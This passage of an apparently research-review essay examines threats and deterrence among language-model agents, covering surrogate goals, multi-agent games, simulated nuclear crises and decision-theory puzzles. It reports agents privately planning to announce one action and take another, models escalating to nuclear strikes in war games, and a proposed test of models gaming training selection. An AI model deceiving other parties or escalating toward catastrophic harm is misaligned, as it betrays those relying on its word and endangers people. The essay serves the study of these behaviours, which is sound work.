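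The last column comes from 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody is threatening to burn it. For example, an agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might waste Bob's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The three-step method caused the fewest changes of this kind because it alters a scenario only when it detects a surrogate threat.

The simple prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats. It made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-4's scores on those tests stayed about the same, but it refused far more questions about its own attitudes. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on general ability. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall.

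These results show that a model can treat two threats alike, but the experiment included no threatener (Alice), so it didn't test whether she would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening it. The target's only options were to give in or refuse. With more options, such as Bob's agent answering hostile advertisements with friendly ones, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to burning money should be.

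A surrogate goal also copies the model's mistakes. If a model gives in to bluffs about hostile advertising, a well-implemented surrogate goal will make it give in equally often to bluffs about burning money. Bob no longer risks harm if Alice carries out a threat, but his agent is as easy to bluff as before.

### Do models do what they announce?

The credibility of an announcement depends on how often the announcer follows through. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6. Each group of five agents played one of six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their intended actions one after another, with later agents seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, each agent chose an action, which could differ from its announcement. After seeing the results, the agents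 rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5, and their next planning prompt included these ratings.

How often each model broke its announcements varied widely by game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of them in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a restaurant bill equally and each is therefore tempted to order the expensive meal. It broke only 15.3 percent in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Claude kept every announcement in Weakest Link but broke 61.9 percent in a game where one agent has to take a loss to save the whole group. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent.

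In the games where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches followed a private plan to announce one thing and do another. In the game that needs a volunteer, however, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's breaches were planned, and the rest came after it had heard the others.

The design probably makes planned breaches more common. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may suggest to the agent that the two can differ. Each agent also saw its own plan again before announcing and before acting, so it isn't surprising that it followed the plan. Shi and colleagues add that a written plan may not reflect what drives the model's choice.

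Past conduct predicted later conduct well in some groups and poorly in others. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents broke between 90 and 100 percent of their announcements in every round. Claude agents broke all of theirs in the first round, 6 percent in the second and between 12 and 28 percent after that.

In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents nearly always announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98.4 percent of their announcements but earned an average of 2.99, close to the 3 that each agent gets if everyone orders the cheap meal. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each. The expensive meal always earns the person ordering it more, so anyone judging by payoffs would have found Llama's announcements credible, even though the agents rarely carried them out.

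These announcements aren't quite threats, because the agents don't make their stated actions conditional on anyone else's choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would carry out a costly punishment after another agent defied it.

### When models read announcements differently

Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. One Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 a round, while the others earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama earned 0.02 and the others 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Shi and colleagues attribute them to Llama treating announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as non-binding. When the others announce the cheap meal but order the expensive one, Llama orders the cheap meal and still pays a fifth of the bill for their expensive ones.

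Llama did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, earning 0.23 with the GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents. If Llama was trusting misleading announcements, hearing more of them would not have helped.

We can work out how often Llama ordered the cheap meal from an example in the experiment's prompts. Each expensive order costs everyone at the table 1.2, but still leaves the person who places it 3.8 better off than the cheap meal would. If the other four order the expensive meal, Llama gets −1.8 from the cheap meal and 2 from the expensive one. Its average of 0.82 with the GPT-5.2 agents therefore means it ordered the cheap meal in about 31 percent of rounds. The same calculation gives about 52 percent with the Claude agents. The majority's earnings are consistent with these figures, so Llama often did not follow the others' announcements.

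Llama's behavior when grouped with copies of itself is also hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' explanation. The other copies announced expensive meals, but Llama ordered the cheap one almost every time. Perhaps Llama tends to choose the cheap meal anyway, and the announcements affect its choice less than they seem to. An experimenter could test this by giving Llama the same history twice and changing only what the others announce.

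GPT-5.2 and Claude adjusted to each other quickly. In the first round, both announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one about 90 percent of the time. By the fourth round, both were truthfully announcing the expensive meal. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4, even though everybody still earned 2. The ratings seem to reflect whether announcements were accurate, and accurately announcing a harmful action makes a threat believable.

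Misreading an announcement could also hurt an entrant in the entry game. Suppose one incumbent follows through on 90 percent of its announcements that it will fight, and another on only 10 percent. An entrant that believes every announcement stays out of both markets and gives up an expected 0.8 in the second, while one that ignores them all enters both and loses an expected 0.8 in the first. To choose well, an entrant would need to know how often each incumbent follows through, and Shi and colleagues' results suggest that a model's record in one game poorly predicts its behavior in another.

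The misreading matters more in some games than in others. The gaps were at most 0.45 in a game about contributing to a shared pool, and below 0.40 in three of the other games. In the Diner's Dilemma, a trusting agent's restraint directly saves the other diners money, which isn't true of most of these games.

### Losing track of a commitment

An agent may also break its word out of confusion. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models shared a pool of resources that each needed for its own projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before buying, and both got nothing if together they bought more than the pool contained. Every model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with full information, but pairs overdrew the pool in 15.7 percent of rounds. Some agents lost track of what they had agreed to, while others stuck to an early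 proposal or split everything equally when another split would have earned more.

The messages still helped, even though they weren't binding. When the agents' interests conflicted most, pairs that could talk achieved 63 percent of the best possible joint reward, compared with 18 percent for pairs that couldn't. Mixing models did not hurt in those conditions either. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini achieved 79.8 percent together, more than either achieved with a copy of itself. Perhaps the results differ from those for Shi and colleagues' diners because here both agents lose if they misjudge each other.

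Yao and colleagues' negotiations contained no threats. But an agent that forgets its promises could presumably also forget its threats, and a rival that noticed would have less reason to hold back next time.

### When the other side can no longer punish

The last round of a repeated game is a simple test of deterrence because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and told them in advance how many rounds there would be. In the ten-round cooperation games, which include the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round, more than 54 percent in every round up to the ninth, and never in the tenth.

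Defecting at the end is what we would expect from a player that cooperates to avoid retaliation. However, any model that has read about these games may also have learned that players are supposed to defect at the end. A stricter test would give the model the same history at the same point but tell it that the game will continue. If the model cooperates because of the threat of retaliation, it should go back to cooperating.

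Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with the 10 to 20 percent that Affonso gives for people. Fear of retaliation can't explain that, with no rounds left. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, or may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. Claude does retaliate, cooperating only 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent defected. So an opponent has good reason not to defect against Claude, even if Claude's own cooperation is not a response to a threat.

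These figures are less certain than the size of the study suggests, because the newest and largest models played only scripted opponents, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Models' dispositions also changed a lot between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, so a threat that deters one version of a model may not deter its successor.

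Affonso also included the game of chicken, where backing down is the safe choice. Across the games that measure risk-taking, 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on a scale where 0 means never taking the risky option. Models this cautious would probably back down whether or not a threat was credible.

### Changing what a threat costs to carry out

The ultimatum game can test for empty threats because a responder that refuses an offer loses the amount offered. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several earlier studies found that language models reject low offers, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act purely as rational maximisers. The credibility of a responder's threat to refuse therefore depends on its prompt, which the proposer may not know.

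*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models every whole-dollar offer below half, for pots of several sizes, which separates the effect of unfairness from that of cost. An offer of $2 out of $10 is as unfair as $20 out of $100, but refusing the second costs ten times as much. The study also induced emotional states before the offer, and most models refused more often after sadness or disgust than in a neutral state, although the money was the same. The paper's explanation is that this effect is well known in people and probably appears in the training text. Whatever the cause, a proposer can't predict from the payoffs alone how likely a refusal is.

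The proposer has to judge whether the threat of refusal is credible. In Affonso's games, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the money, far more than subgame perfection requires. They may have expected a low offer to be refused, or they may have treated an even split as fair. The dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse, can help distinguish these explanations. If a model offers 45 percent in the ultimatum game and 40 percent in the dictator game, the prospect of refusal accounts for only 5 percentage points of its offer.

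In a long chain-store game, where an incumbent faces one potential entrant after another, a small chance that the incumbent is tough is enough to make the threat to fight work, because an ordinary incumbent then fights early entrants to look tough. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) restates this result and shows that with public signals, complete deterrence in very long games is possible only if fighting costs the incumbent no more than a certain amount. If a language model playing the entrant followed this logic, it would be more willing to enter when fighting is expensive for the incumbent, even if the incumbent's announcement and the entrant's own losses stayed the same.

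None of these language-model experiments tests that prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues' scenarios would be convenient for testing it, because they leave the threatener's cost blank. ScamCo could announce the same rumours at a cost of $50 in one version and $50,000 in another. Both versions would have to state that the damage to the restaurant is the same, since a model might otherwise assume that a more expensive campaign does more harm. The experimenter would also have to remove the instruction to ignore threats that aren't credible, to see whether the model ignores them unprompted.

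A model might still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in a real negotiation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that this risk is particularly high in simulations that look nothing like the settings where people now use such agents. In textbook games, a model may also know the standard answer. An ordinary supply contract with a cancellation threat within the correspondence would be harder to recognise as a test, and the model would have to work out for itself whether the supplier could afford to cancel.

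## Do language-model agents deter one another in simulated crises?

In war games between language models, each model plays the leader of a country, and the countries can threaten and attack each other over many turns. Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early version in 2024, with agents based on five models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. A policy brief from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, adds that the model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

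How much a model escalates is weak evidence about whether threats deter it, since even a model that often attacks may hold back when a threat is serious. Later studies address deterrence more directly by recording agents' announcements separately from their actions, changing one feature of a game at a time, and repeating the same prompt to see how much the answers vary.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

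Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In one of the seven scenarios, allies watch for signs of weakness. In two, a rising power challenges a declining one. The other four have deadlines and involve a race for minerals, a standoff over a strategic territory, fear of a first strike, and a government facing overthrow.

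On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its rival's next action, and then produces a signal and an action, which need not match. In the signal, the model says what it intends to do now and what it would do if the rival acted in a certain way. It chooses the action from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. The models see only verbal descriptions of these options, but Payne gives each a score. Returning all forces to their starting positions scores 0, nuclear signalling 125, a first tactical nuclear strike 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

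Both sides choose at the same time, and each sees the other's signal and action only on the next turn. Announcing this turn's action therefore can't deter the rival this turn. Only the conditional part of the signal, which concerns later turns, can work as a threat.

The models wrote a lot about such threats. Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85 percent of Claude's games, 71 percent of Gemini's and 62 percent of GPT-5.2's. Claude referred to credibility 9.2 times a game on average, Gemini 6.8 times and GPT-5.2 4.1 times. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of turns, while GPT-5.2 never did.

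### Did the threats work?

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone. The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of the 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above. For nuclear strikes or worse, the figure was 18 percent in the main text and 4 out of 28 (14 percent) in an appendix. De-escalation followed 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats (27 percent).

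These rates are hard to interpret because Payne doesn't say how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The threats were fairly effective if that figure was 10 percent, but they made de-escalation less likely if it was 40 percent.

The measure also misses much of what deterrence does. If a country threatens to retaliate against a nuclear strike and its rival keeps fighting with conventional weapons, the threat may have worked, but Payne counts it as a failure because the rival stayed at the same level. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Any threats that helped prevent further escalation without prompting a step down would also count as failures.

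GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats, so the overall rate mostly reflects how rivals responded to that one model. Claude made 34. It wrote about credibility more than twice as often as GPT-5.2, but rivals de-escalated at almost the same rate, after 29 percent of Claude's threats and 27 percent of GPT-5.2's.

The rules also penalize giving in. The side that escalates more gains territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and the game ends once either side leads by 5 points. In one standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and wrote that it was close to total victory. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright. A large enough escalation can therefore end the game before the rival can retaliate.

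No model chose any of the eight conciliatory options. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may make models unable to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. But both the rules and the scenarios punish concessions directly. In the alliance scenario, for example, the model is told that backing down will cause its partners to defect to the rival.

### A reputation for restraint

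In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models. Its average action scored 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. It repeatedly made threats but rarely carried them out. In one alliance crisis, it warned that it would respond to nuclear use with "appropriate measures" when Claude was already using tactical nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 had gone no further than nuclear signalling.

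Payne argues that GPT-5.2 gained a reputation for passivity. Its rivals predicted that it would hold back, as it usually did, so they escalated undeterred. An incumbent in the entry game would have the same problem if it kept threatening price wars and then accommodating entrants. Entrants could predict that it would accommodate them, so its threats would not keep them out.

The credibility ratings only partly support this account. Each turn, the models rated whether their rival followed through on its conditional threats. In games without deadlines, rivals rated GPT-5.2 highly credible 43 percent of the time, slightly less often than Claude at 46 percent. GPT-5.2's figure rose to 67 percent in games with deadlines, where it escalated much more. So its rivals didn't find it unusually credible while it was passive. It seems more likely that they discounted its threats because it hadn't carried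 them out.

It is less clear that GPT-5.2's passivity caused its rivals to escalate. Claude's average action rose only from 187 without deadlines to 198 with them, even though GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. Claude also won all three of its open-ended games against Gemini, which was far from passive. Claude's averages combine all its opponents, however, so it may still have taken advantage of GPT-5.2 in particular. Comparing Claude's choices against each opponent from similar positions would be a better test.

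Payne also claims that credibility on both sides can speed up conflict, citing a game in which two copies of Claude rated each other as credible and finished in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as credible, and their game lasted 40 turns. With only one game per model, and in different scenarios, we can't tell how credibility affected the length of the games.

### What deadlines changed

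Twelve of the games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with deadlines and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them, compared with 17 percent of its games without deadlines. Claude won all of its games without deadlines but 33 percent of those with them. All three all-out nuclear wars happened in games with deadlines, but only Gemini started one deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, and the simulation's random accidents turned both into all-out war.

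On the last turn of the minerals game, GPT-5.2 stopped holding back and used a nuclear weapon. It wrote that it did so because it was behind and had "no future turn to recover". It also wrote that the strike might invite retaliation, though the game left no turn for that. If this text reflects what drove the choice, GPT-5.2 escalated because it was about to lose, rather than because its opponent could no longer retaliate.

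The scenarios with deadlines were also more alarming in other ways. In the first-strike scenario, the side that hesitates faces total annihilation, and the overthrow scenario includes the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, which suggests the deadline matters, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

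### A game that ends with the first attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing. An agent does best if only it attacks, next best if neither attacks, worse if both attack, and worst if only the other attacks. These outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the game ends as soon as either agent attacks.

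In the baseline, the agents don't know how many periods there are. One variation adds a third agent. In another, the agents know that there are exactly ten periods, and in the last, they can send public messages. Chupilkin ran 20 games for each model in each version, 320 in total. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

| Version | All models | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet |
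|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65 | 95 | 90 | 75 | 0 |
| Three agents | 81.3 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 30 |
| Known ten periods | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public messages | 42.5 | 90 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

Fear of retaliation can't explain any of the restraint in these games, because the victim of an attack never gets another move. An agent may still hold back because attacking ends a profitable peace. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and add up over time, with nothing earned after the game ends. Against a peaceful rival, attacking earns 5 and never attacking earns 3/(1 − δ), so peace is better if δ is above 0.4. But this isn't deterrence, because the rules take away the attacker's future earnings whatever the rival would have liked to do.

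The rival matters because each agent has to guess whether the other is about to attack, and attacking first avoids the worst outcome. GPT-5 often gave this as its reason for attacking. Attacks became more common with a third agent, possibly because each agent then had another potential attacker to worry about.

The prompt doesn't say whether payoffs add up over periods. Claude Sonnet treated them as cumulative and wrote about preserving the payoffs from continued peace, while GPT-5 often compared the four outcomes as if the game had only one period. Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from how they interpreted the instructions.

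With a known ending, 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. Many agents explained this by backward induction, and Gemini concluded that attacking from the start was the only subgame-perfect strategy. This is correct for the payoffs above, but it doesn't follow from their ranking alone. If both agents plan to attack in period 10, staying peaceful in period 9 earns 3 + 1 = 4, while attacking a peaceful rival earns 5. But if mutual peace were worth 4.5, staying peaceful would earn 5.5, and both agents could stay peaceful until the last period without either gaining from an earlier attack. Gemini may have applied a textbook result without checking that it fitted this game.

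Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to reassurance and shared expectations. The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well, because agents can't read each other's messages until the second period. With messaging, the number of games with a first-period attack fell from 51 to 33, and the number with any attack fell from 52 to 34, so the whole decline of 18 games came before anyone had read a message. Perhaps the agents expected messages to help later, or perhaps the mention of communication made the game sound more cooperative. Telling agents about the channel but never delivering their messages would help separate the effect of the messages from that of the prompt.

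### Where does the escalation come from?

A model that writes fluently about credibility may be repeating what strategists have written. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and cover much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also keep their doubts private and exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would use them. If a model learned from this material, its training data would contain many more examples of threats than of retreats.

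League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found a clear case of repetition in their Napoleonic war games, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. But they suspect that the design of the nuclear games matters more than the training text. In their own simulated nuclear crisis, the players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The two countries avoided war, both before and after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms.

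They ran each version only a few times, and their game differs from Payne's in more than one way, so this is not a direct replication. But the results do show that agents can find a way out of a nuclear crisis under different rules. League and Dawson propose to test one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the game sets the model's goals and whether the model chooses from a menu.

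Payne considers the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models to behave as they did. He replies that each model played both countries and kept its own style, and that the three models behaved very differently with the same prompts. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the prompts and scoring could still have made all of them more aggressive.

Small changes to a prompt can also change what models recommend. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, which they expanded into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They ran each prompt five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers were the same for only 43 percent of prompts. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 to 23 percent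 across models. This share rose for three models when the researchers told them the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Seven models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

Most of these nuclear answers were threats. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use more often than any other model, but only 1.9 percent of the time. This looks far below Payne's finding of tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. Part of the gap arises because the two sides made about 31 choices between them in the average game of his tournament. With a 1.9 percent chance at each choice, about 45 percent of games would include a nuclear strike. Making a single decision on paper is also a very different task from playing a long contest against an aggressive opponent.

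Other studies change the framing more deliberately. In a simulated dispute over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that emphasising law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested models on 490 prisoner's dilemmas that gave only the payoffs, and the vast majority of models chose to defect. Chupilkin's bare prompt may therefore have encouraged attacks because nothing in it reminded the models that anyone would suffer, whereas Payne's scenarios may have encouraged them by being dramatic. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

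Developers and users may be able to use this sensitivity to make models more cautious. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested simple changes to a model's settings and prompt in a 14-day war game, and recommends trying more such changes. The study used a single small model without safety training, so the results may not apply to the larger models in Payne's tournament.

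Few studies compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive, according to Jensen and colleagues. Payne compares his models with history and theories of strategy, but his games had no human players. Adding human players wouldn't fully show how people would act in a real crisis, because, as League and Dawson note, people in war games also tend to act more readily than they would in reality.

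The losses in these games are simulated, and Payne's rules don't count deaths. A nuclear exchange destroys forces, but territory usually decides the winner, so a country can lose cities and still win. A leader who cared about those cities might give in to a threat that a player trying to win the game would ignore. The models' failure to back down could therefore be a sensible response to the scoring, and they might give in to the same threat if the losses mattered to them.

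### Changing only the rival's response

An experimenter could apply the entry-game test, which changes only the rival's response, to a turn midway through one of Payne's games. The history, forces and public threats would stay the same. In one version, the model receives reliable intelligence that the rival's leader has secretly ordered a nuclear response to any nuclear strike. In the other, it receives reliable intelligence that the leader has secretly ordered the forces not to respond. If the prospect of retaliation deters the model, it should strike more often in the second version.

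A test of deterrence works better if it changes the rival's orders about retaliation than if it removes the rival's weapons. A country without weapons can't retaliate, but it also can't attack first, so a model might behave differently because it faces less danger or has a better chance of winning. Changing the orders affects only the rival's willingness to retaliate. A third version could include a similar order about something irrelevant, such as naval exercises, to check that the model isn't just reacting to an order to hold fire.

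The game would also have to continue after the strike, and losses from retaliation would have to count towards the result. Otherwise the difference gives a model playing to win no reason to act differently. Since answers to the same prompt vary so much, each version needs many runs. With 400 runs per version, the standard error of the difference between two strike rates is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points would be fairly clear.

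Chupilkin's game would make an even cleaner test. Suppose the rival is a program that never attacks first, and the agent knows its rule. With the payoffs above and a 20 percent chance that each period leads to another, staying peaceful earns an expected 3/0.8 = 3.75 points and attacking earns 5, so a payoff-maximising agent attacks. If the program also takes 4 points from an agent that attacks it, attacking earns 1, and the same agent stays peaceful. The game ends after an attack in both versions, and the agent has no reason to strike first out of fear, so the difference in attack rates would measure how far retaliation deters it.

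## What changes when agents can predict or bind each other's conduct?

An agent that knows its rival's decision rule can predict how the rival would respond to an attack without attacking. Software agents may have this knowledge more often than people do, because one program can read another's code, run a copy of it, or watch identical copies elsewhere. A threat can then deter attacks from the first encounter. The agent making the threat still has to learn that a response it never carries out benefits it, and most training methods don't credit the response for that benefit.

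### Rewards for what an agent would have done

In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits to Vladimir Nesov, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Once the coin has come up tails, the agent gains nothing by paying. Yet an agent that would pay gains an average of (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 per toss, while one that would refuse gains nothing.

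*Embedded Agency* compares this to a card game that needs no special predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob, who understands how Alice plays, then states his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half every time and she loses 25 cents.

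Training by policy gradient, which shifts an agent towards the actions that brought it more reward, gets the mugging wrong. Suppose the agent pays with probability x on tails, and the predictor, which knows x, hands over the $10,000 with probability x on heads. The average reward is

½ × (−100x) + ½ × 10,000x = 4,950x,

so it rises at a rate of 4,950 as x rises. But on tails the agent sees that paying earns −100 and refusing earns 0, and on heads it takes no action that could receive credit. The estimated rate is therefore ½ × (−100) = −50, and the agent learns to refuse. The missing 5,000 is the effect of the policy on the predictor, which the standard method leaves out because it assumes that the environment doesn't react to the policy itself.

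A search that scores whole policies doesn't have this problem. It might try x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, find that they average 1,980 and 2,970, and move towards paying. Even ten tosses are usually enough to compare always paying with always refusing, because paying earns more unless all ten are tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance. However, the predictor has to know which policy is being tested each time.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) suggests a smaller change, crediting each choice with the reward from the whole episode, including reward received before the choice. The paper argues that an agent trained this way would optimise its policy as a whole. This can work if the earlier reward depended on a forecast of the choice the agent then makes. It doesn't work here, because the $10,000 arrives in episodes that contain no choice. Putting several tosses into one episode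 wouldn't help either, because the payout would depend on x and not on whether the agent paid that time, so crediting the payout to that choice would only add noise.

A trainer who controls the predictor can correct the estimate. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that run a copy of the agent on a history that never happened. One gives the agent +1 if it would have acted the same way had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise. If the predictor in the mugging runs a copy of the agent, the trainer can treat the copy's decision as the agent's own action and credit that decision with the $10,000. This adds 5,000 to the estimate and gives the correct total of 4,950.

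The same gap appears outside puzzles whenever a deployed policy changes the world it acts in. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that most work on reinforcement learning ignores this effect. Earlier methods that account for it retrain the agent repeatedly and end at a policy that is stable but not the best available. In the mugging, such an agent would take the last forecast as given and stop paying, and further retraining would not lead it to start again.

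### Threats have the same structure

A threat also pays off in the episodes in which the agent doesn't carry it out. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game would fight with probability q, and the entrant predicts this well enough to stay out with probability q. The incumbent's average reward is

2q + (1 − q)(1 − 2q) = 1 − q + 2q².

The incumbent earns 2 if it would always fight and 1 if it would always accommodate. When its probability of fighting an entrant is q = 1/2, raising q slightly increases its average reward at a rate of 1. But the policy gradient counts only the half of rounds in which the entrant enters. Fighting in those rounds earns 2 less than accommodating, so the estimated rate is −1 and the incumbent learns to accommodate. A search over whole policies would learn to fight from the same starting point. If it took small steps from below q = 1/4, it would also end at accommodation,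 because there a higher q loses more reward through fighting than it gains through deterrence.

The target of a threat can also learn the wrong policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer that predicts how agents would respond and threatens only those it expects to pay. Suppose a threatened agent loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. An agent that learns from the threats it receives will learn to pay, so it will keep receiving them. An agent that would refuse receives none if the predictions are perfect. If the blackmailer mispredicts with probability e, an agent that would refuse loses 100e on average, and one that would pay loses 10(1 − e). Refusing is then better only if e is below 1/11, so the argument for never paying depends on the blackmailer being fairly accurate.

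An agent that follows an "updateless" decision theory chooses its policy before taking its observations into account. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories*, such an agent pays in counterfactual mugging and resists simple blackmail. Updateless theories suit cases where an agent's payoff depends on what it would do in situations other than its own, as it does when the agent makes or receives a threat.

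### What learners do when others know their policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions. In their self-driving car example, an experimenter who randomly chose a careful or aggressive driving style each day, without other drivers knowing, might find that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little travel time. But once many careful self-driving cars are on the road and people know that they always yield, other drivers cut them off. They cite reports that this already happens. If other drivers knew that a car would sometimes refuse to yield, they might cut it off so seldom that it rarely had to refuse.

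In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box that contains a small sum. A predictor has put a larger sum in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between two principles. Taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, but agents that take only the opaque box can expect to leave with more.

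In Bell and colleagues' version, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability x, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability, then taking only the opaque box earns 10x on average and taking both earns 10x + 5. Taking both earns 5 more for any given x, but the policy's average payoff is 5 + 5x, which is highest when the agent always takes only the opaque box.

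Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. They prove that a learner that estimates the value of each action, keeps trying all of them and increasingly picks the best can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, that means taking both boxes and earning 5 instead of 10. A learner that stops exploring could keep taking one box because it no longer tests taking both. Exploration therefore makes the learner lose a profitable reputation for taking one box, just as it gradually weakened the incumbent's threat.

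Some learners never settle on a policy. In one of the paper's problems, Death has gone to whichever of two cities he expects the agent to choose. The best policy is to toss a coin, but a learner that nearly always picks the city it currently rates higher can't do that, so its policy keeps changing.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that simple learners facing Newcomb's problem found the choice with the highest expected utility. This is compatible with Bell and colleagues' less favourable result if the predictors differ. If a predictor foresees each individual action, including exploratory ones, with 99 percent accuracy, taking one box earns 9.9 on average and taking both earns 5.1, and the difference shows up directly in the learner's rewards. Bell and colleagues' predictor has only the probabilities of the learner's actions, which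 they consider more realistic for software that can randomise. They note that learners which assign values to whole policies end up with the best policy among those the learners consider, and they leave policy-gradient methods to later work.

For language models, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test based on counterfactual mugging. The experimenter tells a model that training will keep only models that give an answer they would otherwise avoid, and then asks the question. The paper gives no results for this test. A model's answer would be hard to interpret because its training text contains many discussions of such puzzles.

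Varying the predictor's accuracy and the size of the prize would tell us more. In the standard counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy when the predictor is more than 50.5 percent accurate. With a prize of $200 instead of $10,000, the threshold rises to 75 percent. At 60 percent accuracy, a model that calculates what its policy is worth would pay only when the prize is $10,000, while a model that has merely memorized the recommended answer would probably pay in both versions.

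### Programs that cooperate with their copies

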